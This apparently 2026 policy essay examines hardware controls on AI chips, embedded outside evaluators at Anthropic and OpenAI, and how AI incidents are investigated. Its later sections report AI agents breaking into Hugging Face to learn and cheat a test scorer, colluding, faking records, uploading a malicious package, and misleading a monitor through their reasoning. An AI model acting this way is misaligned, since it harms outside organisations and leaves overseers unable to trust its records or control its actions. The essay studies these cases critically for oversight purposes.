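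The reply also shows only where the chip's secret key is. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract the key. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer holding the key in Malaysia and take the chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by fingerprints of the hardware itself, and re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. These results are promising, but they don't show whether the method can tell a million chips apart.

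Off-switches go beyond reporting by disabling the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

The chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each of which does a simple job that the chip can't work without, such as routing data. A block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and if the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the power comes on, and each operation uses one unit of what the licence adds. When the allowance runs out, the block stops working. Old licences can't be reused because the next nonce will be different.

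Each off-switch block in Petrie's design needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. Petrie wants so many because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, so it could still meet its goal if someone unlocked a few. An earlier proposal would put the off-switch in firmware and use security hardware that chips already have. Petrie considers this the fastest way to deploy an off-switch, but more exposed to a physical attack on a single weak point.

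The authoriser in this scheme has a fourth power, which is to stop the chip by withholding authorisation. It doesn't need to install firmware to do this, and it can't read the chip's memory.

Petrie and other researchers have also proposed a more general design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate secure processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, would monitor the chip and enforce rules, such as a limit on how many chips can train one model together. An update could change the rules after sale, so governments wouldn't have to agree on all of them before manufacture. Updates make the design more useful than a fixed off-switch, but they also make it much more important who controls them.

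### The security objection

Firmware is hard to inspect because suppliers often deliver it as machine code without the source. The circuits underneath are even harder to examine. Erasing the disks and installing a clean operating system leaves the firmware unchanged.

Altered firmware can also hide the alteration. A tool that inspects firmware often has to read it through the running firmware, which can return a saved copy of the original. Attestation partly solves this, because the chip measures the firmware before it starts. But attestation can miss an attack that exploits a flaw after start-up. It also fails if the supplier is the attacker, since the supplier can sign malicious firmware and publish a matching reference value.

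A mandatory control at this level would therefore be a serious liability if it had a flaw, because an intruder could exploit it on every chip of that model and owners might never be sure they had removed the intruder. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, makes this argument even about required location checks.

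The stakes are higher for an off-switch. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the authorisation keys could issue unlimited licences, and that anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. A lost connection could also stop the chips, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days and a backup way to deliver them. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's Reber notes that hospitals and air-traffic systems use the company's chips. This is a good argument against an off-switch in every chip, though most proposals cover only advanced AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

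One reply is to build only the reporting function. I find this convincing for sabotage, because an intruder could do little damage through a channel that only sends signed measurements. It does less to protect privacy, because reports on location and workload can reveal a company's plans. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting such information among the unsolved problems.

Another option is to publish the designs. Nvidia has released the source code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, so customers can check what it collects, but this doesn't let them check the firmware below it. Even with open firmware, an owner would need to confirm that the published code produces the exact file on the chip, and that the chip's circuits match the published design.

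Petrie suggests checking the circuits by taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the alteration affected only 1 chip in 10,000, the chance would be about 3%. Sampling would therefore work well against a backdoor in every chip but badly against one meant for a particular customer. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and proposes several layers of checks with neutral outside verifiers.

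Several parties could also share control of the keys. If any three of five parties can sign a licence, a thief needs three keys instead of one, but three parties can also stop the chips by refusing to sign. Requiring four signatures makes theft harder but lets any two parties block a licence. If the parties refuse to sign a firmware update, the old version usually stays in place, so shared control seems much safer for updates than for an off-switch.

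### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In May 2025, US Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track AI chips and possibly prevent them from starting up in restricted countries. According to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*, Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, while Nvidia said it couldn't track its products after sale.

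On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chips the company sold in China. TRT World reported that the regulator mentioned the American proposals and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Reber wrote that the chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

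The American proposals gave China a reason to ask about backdoors in the H20, but they aren't evidence that it had one. If such controls were already in the chips, Congress would have had less need to require them. Nvidia's denial is hard to verify because nobody can easily prove that a complicated chip has no backdoor. The denial also covers only what the chips contain, not what Nvidia could add with a signed update.

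When Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025, it described the service as optional and again denied having hardware tracking or kill switches. The software could nevertheless estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. This method doesn't require tracking hardware, so both statements can be true, but the distinction may not matter to customers who don't want Nvidia to know where their chips are.

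On 30 November 2026, while lawmakers were investigating whether its chips had reached China, Nvidia began requiring specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the location and identity of their chips for export audits. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not announced any penalties for customers who refuse. Fleet Intelligence is still a reporting system, so the new requirement doesn't show that the Chinese regulator was right about remote shutdown.

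### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop buyers from diverting exported chips to China. The original Senate version called for built-in location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It also ordered a study of further measures, such as tamper prevention and checks on what chips are computing, which the government could later require.

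The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. This version didn't require tracking technology or remote shutdown, and it let companies count existing security practices towards compliance, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, still called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

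But Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives privately agreed they could track chips, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence about two weeks later suggests that at least some form of tracking is feasible.

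The draft that Newsroom America describes would accept inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip. "Attestation" here means a sworn statement by the company, not a report signed by a chip, and the statement is much easier to fake.

Supporters and opponents also disagree about whether the bill could lead to kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says it "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. The clause therefore counters the claim that the bill would force Nvidia to build a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid Nvidia from building one.

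Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, but Congress still had to pass the package. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

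It would help the government find a diverted chip but wouldn't turn the chip off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Operators of advanced chips would need a licence, and each chip would have to verify that licence before going online. This would require something like the licence checks in Petrie's design and a decision about who holds the keys.

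## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

People who work at an AI company learn in an ordinary week what its engineers worry about and which of their own test results surprised them. An auditor can't learn this from a chip's signed report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as Infobae reports. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, on quite different terms.

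### What employee-like access includes

No standard defines what access an embedded evaluator gets, and a company can grant each kind separately. The evaluator might receive a company laptop, a desk, the source code, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the training data, and internal staff messages about this material. The evaluator might also be free to question anyone who works there and publish the results.

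The laptop and the desk mostly serve to provide the other kinds of access, since they let a company show an outsider sensitive files without sending copies elsewhere. Messages and conversations are harder to replace, because an evaluator can request a document only after learning or guessing that it exists, while an employee can mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

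The phrase also doesn't make clear which employee the company means, because few of its staff can see everything. Anthropic uses its own risk assessment teams as the comparison. METR proposed in October that outside experiments should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". According to Mother Jones, that would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

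Publishing is the one area where evaluators need more freedom than employees. Employees generally need permission to write about confidential work, so an evaluator with the same rights might learn a great deal but be unable to tell the public any of it. Much of the negotiation in 2026 was about how much more freedom to publish evaluators should have.

### Terms before the autumn of 2026

Outsiders had tested unreleased models for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations, starting with GPT-4, in which outside teams used their own methods to test early checkpoints for a particular ability or risk.

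METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, went further. It examined how four companies used AI internally, and none of them had the right to approve the report. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report and sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

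The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about this only when it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without any announcement at any point before it approved information for the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. Even an unused right to withdraw gives a company some influence, because the evaluators know it could leave if they press too hard.

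METR admits that its working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment about which claims were weak.

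When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, it counted five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October as part of a three-tier access system. According to CNA, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. Those in the third tier get employee-like access and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

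METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will then consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, but the details of its access and reporting were not yet settled.

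Anthropic says an evaluator of the most advanced models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its own first tier does not meet the publishing condition. Anthropic defends this by saying that new reviewers need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship.

According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff may share information with the six people from METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

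The agreement excludes three subjects, which limits the audit. Without customer data, METR can't search users' conversations for misbehaviour that appears only in everyday use. Excluding legally privileged material could matter a good deal after an incident if a company's lawyers ran the internal inquiry. Model architecture, the design of the network, is an obvious trade secret, but it is hard to study a model's activations without learning something about its architecture. Even the token probabilities used in Carlini and colleagues' attack revealed a model's width. The agreement therefore seems better suited to examining Anthropic's conduct and records than to the white-box tests that Apollo Research recommends.

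Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is weak on one important point, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, chooses its examiners.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports. Krell made this prediction the day after the announcement, and six people who know what they are looking for may do better than Krell expects. But they can't read everything, so their results will depend on who chooses the questions. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and criteria.

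### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff.

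The terms for Apollo Research, which the commentator Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. They will examine whether training encouraged such subversion, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

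METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

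Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides hope to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. Because its access is mainly meant to improve OpenAI's models, Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

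The two arrangements with the clearest terms compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and premises | Six people with company computers and offices | Six people working within OpenAI for four months |
| Models and records | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour |
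| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Questions to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved staff, and others only with OpenAI's involvement |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
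| Right to comment on redactions | May say whether they were justified | May explain how they affect its conclusions |

The most restrictive part of Apollo's agreement covers talking to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may question. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

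Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system stopped working for two weeks. Apollo could check the system's records for the gap and publish the finding if it was there. If the records were unavailable or unclear, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

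The rule fairly aims to keep gossip and misunderstandings out of the report, and OpenAI might find a public refusal embarrassing. However, Von Arx says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's Slack messages, where staff might have discussed the failure when it happened. Apollo therefore has to find independent evidence without access to one of the best places to look for it.

Several critics say these terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at OpenAI. Both are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them, because employees don't normally need approval to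 talk to a colleague. Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI responded in a statement to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims.

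That is a reasonable defence of the access, but not of calling it "employee-like". A team with a well-defined claim to test and the relevant training records may learn more in four months than a team with a laptop and general permission to investigate. But OpenAI has to agree to the scope beforehand, so a serious problem may fall outside what any of the assessors examine.

### Secrets that bear on risk

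OpenAI's terms came out of a dispute over trade secrets that also involved Anthropic. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, both companies feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and as recently as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. This was hard to reconcile with their September statements, in which Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI endorsed the evaluators' "editorial independence". One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

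Anthropic says the Reuters report doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. OpenAI says it wants only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of evaluators' reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, a right to redact can give it almost as much control over what evaluators publish as a right to approve reports would.

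AI companies have reason to fear leaks. An evaluator who learns that one training method produced most of a model's improvement could save a competitor many failed experiments just by mentioning it. Engineers who change jobs take the same kind of knowledge with them, but an evaluator may be working with several competitors at once.

One remedy under discussion was to have company staff observe the evaluators as they worked. An observer might prevent careless copying, but the evaluators would still remember what they had read. Employees would also speak less frankly in front of a company representative, and METR had asked to interview staff privately.

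Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a modest restriction if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't keep its current agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither version would stop an evaluator from finishing at one company and starting at another a month later. Anthropic's agreement instead relies on a separation within METR. The embedded team works under enforceable agreements, and METR's other staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, have no part in its work.

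These measures control where secret information can go, but they don't help when that information is also the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, shows how serious this problem can be. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, to find out whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in its own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

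Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. The loss is greater because METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the data, and others can't try. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration in AI R&D is likely to continue.

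"We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap, worsening the risks that concerned METR.

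The roadmap argument is worth taking seriously because, if the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, a detailed explanation of how one company went faster could add to it. But the argument also matches Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped a rival. A second group of evaluators with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public, though that would mean trusting more people with it.

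The redactions didn't prevent METR from criticising the company. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish says this work is separate from the embedded programme. Reports by the embedded team may contain more evidence, since Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information from them. How much more will depend on how those categories treat information about computing power and training, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.

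### Payment and goodwill

METR takes no payment for its assessments. It says it is funded by donations and can't accept them from employees of leading AI companies, though it does use a significant quantity of free tokens for the companies' models. In August 2026, it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. It could therefore lose a company's goodwill without going out of business.

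Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, writes in a summary of OpenAI's policy that OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties this to the results. That removes the most obvious incentive to report favourable findings, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying it is still relevant to readers of its findings.

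Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR's recent fundraising shows that one well-known evaluator can manage on donations, but newer groups may not be able to. A common fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they assess, though they would still depend on the industry as a whole.

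Money is only part of the problem. METR took no payment for the *Frontier Risk Report* but still softened its approach to protect working relationships. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged a similar pressure in their joint Hugging Face investigation, since a harsh report might deter other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

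More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. A common fund could help protect evaluators from retaliation if it also assigned them to companies. A company could then no longer replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, although it could still refuse to let the evaluator in.

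## What investigators need after an incident

Investigators can work out what happened and why only from the traces an incident left. They have fewer alternatives than auditors, who can often run another test if they can't get a record.

Investigators need records that were preserved before the inquiry started, with reliable timestamps and few gaps. Those records may also come from a party under suspicion. After an AI incident, that party could be the company, which may have failed to contain its model, or the model itself, which wrote much of the record.

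Two cases from 2026 provide most of the evidence on how this works in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a way to message one another, and that about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat on tasks many of them had found impossible.

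In the other case, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The exercises should have had no internet connection, but a setup mistake gave them one.

### From transcripts to reruns

An agent's transcript contains its written reasoning, the commands it issued and the results it received, but the agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. By September, the company had decided that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

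System logs record connections, logins and changes to files. They can confirm or contradict a transcript, especially when they come from a machine that neither the agent nor its developer controls. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Logs are much weaker evidence of motive. OpenAI first reported that its agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and the investigators had to read the agents' reasoning and messages to discover their interest in the scorer.

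An investigator also needs to know which model was running and with which safeguards. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. For the test, OpenAI had switched off Sol's filters against hacking, so the attack doesn't show that an ordinary customer could have got the same behaviour from Sol.

Training records can help explain where a behaviour came from. Anthropic searched its own and found no single cause, but it did find that it had left some exercises out of Claude Mythos 5's training that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It now calls this a mistake. Anthropic found this possible explanation in the records, but testing it required training another version with more of these exercises. That version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared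 with 4.1 for the released model.

Staff can explain how the company compiled a dataset and mention things nobody wrote down. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers on the message board.

Rerunning the model is the most direct way to test an explanation. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic replayed the transcript from just before the model committed to this plan and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model said that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. It reliably abandoned the plan only when a line of text stated that the host was on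 the public internet. The July explanation therefore had some basis but was too generous to the model.

Reruns can also test whether a model's good behaviour was typical. Another Anthropic model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. Replays aren't perfect copies, however, because another model has to generate the replies that originally came from real websites.

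### METR's proposal

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies routinely log incidents of this kind and investigate the worst ones in depth. Its *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Independent researchers would ideally lead the investigations, or at least review them closely.

According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators would ask about the misbehaviour, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also investigate its origin by asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

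To answer these questions, METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The outsiders would also use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model differs. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

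Most of these questions are about the model, but someone whose data the agents took might care more about the company. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models had carried out the hack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An inquiry that explained the agents' motives might not explain that delay.

### Six days at OpenAI

The day after METR published its proposal, it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice after they said their data was too incomplete for firm conclusions.

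| Visit | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full file of messages late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | A rough picture of the cooperation, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A chronology, and the discovery that agents had faked parts of the record |

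OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and its later check suggested that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Of 100 messages picked at random, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six more to a likely sender. Their account of who took part and how the agents organised themselves therefore rests on good evidence. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, they would have had much less evidence and would have missed the faked records.

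The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to an internal server, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Some earlier evidence no longer existed because OpenAI had replaced the internal server on 6 July while fixing its security problem and, by its own account, erased all the messages agents had left there.

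The agreement allowed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The team could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and its response were also out of scope.

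The investigators also couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the kind of rerun that changed Anthropic's mind. The team could report what the agents wrote about their motives but couldn't test it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits. Sol produced well over a thousand pages. Its mistakes included overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two datasets. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Some of the attacking agents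 had also run on Sol, and the team could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Investigators could reduce this risk by hiding the reasoning on some passes or having another developer's model repeat the analysis. The second option might require OpenAI to show its transcripts to a competitor.

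These limits weakened the findings about deception most. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, and all the examples the team found were small, obvious tests. The team may have missed subtler ones. The investigators found few attempts to deceive humans, but they relied on Sol to look for them and didn't have time to read many of the results from its final search for agents evading security checks.

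Redaction seems to have mattered less here than in METR's November report on Anthropic. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The private report had over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published. The team paraphrased some of the others and says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

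### METR's review of Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it was planning an independent review by METR, and it had signed an agreement by early September. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. These terms are clearly better than OpenAI's on the length of the review and the period it can cover. However, Anthropic's summary of the agreement doesn't mention running the models or searching the training data, and its own revised account depended heavily on both.

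Preparing for the review uncovered an incident that Anthropic had missed. Its first account, based on a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, dated the earliest incidents to April. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts outside that search, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, so this finding also depends on Claude's judgement of models in its own family.

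As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report on these incidents. Its report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* points out.

### The comparison with air accidents

Critics of the arrangement at OpenAI have asked for investigations more like those of air accidents, run by a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

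The NTSB can investigate an aviation accident without the permission of the companies involved. Airlines have to report accidents to it and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. Its investigators can enter premises, test parts, and compel people to testify or hand over records. The board chooses its own questions and publishes its own conclusions. Manufacturers and airlines contribute experts, because they know the aircraft best, but they don't write the analysis. US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide information from it.

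With comparable powers, the team at OpenAI could have chosen the dates and the questions and demanded all the transcripts on the first day. Nothing about AI makes those powers technically hard to transfer, but a legislature would have to grant them.

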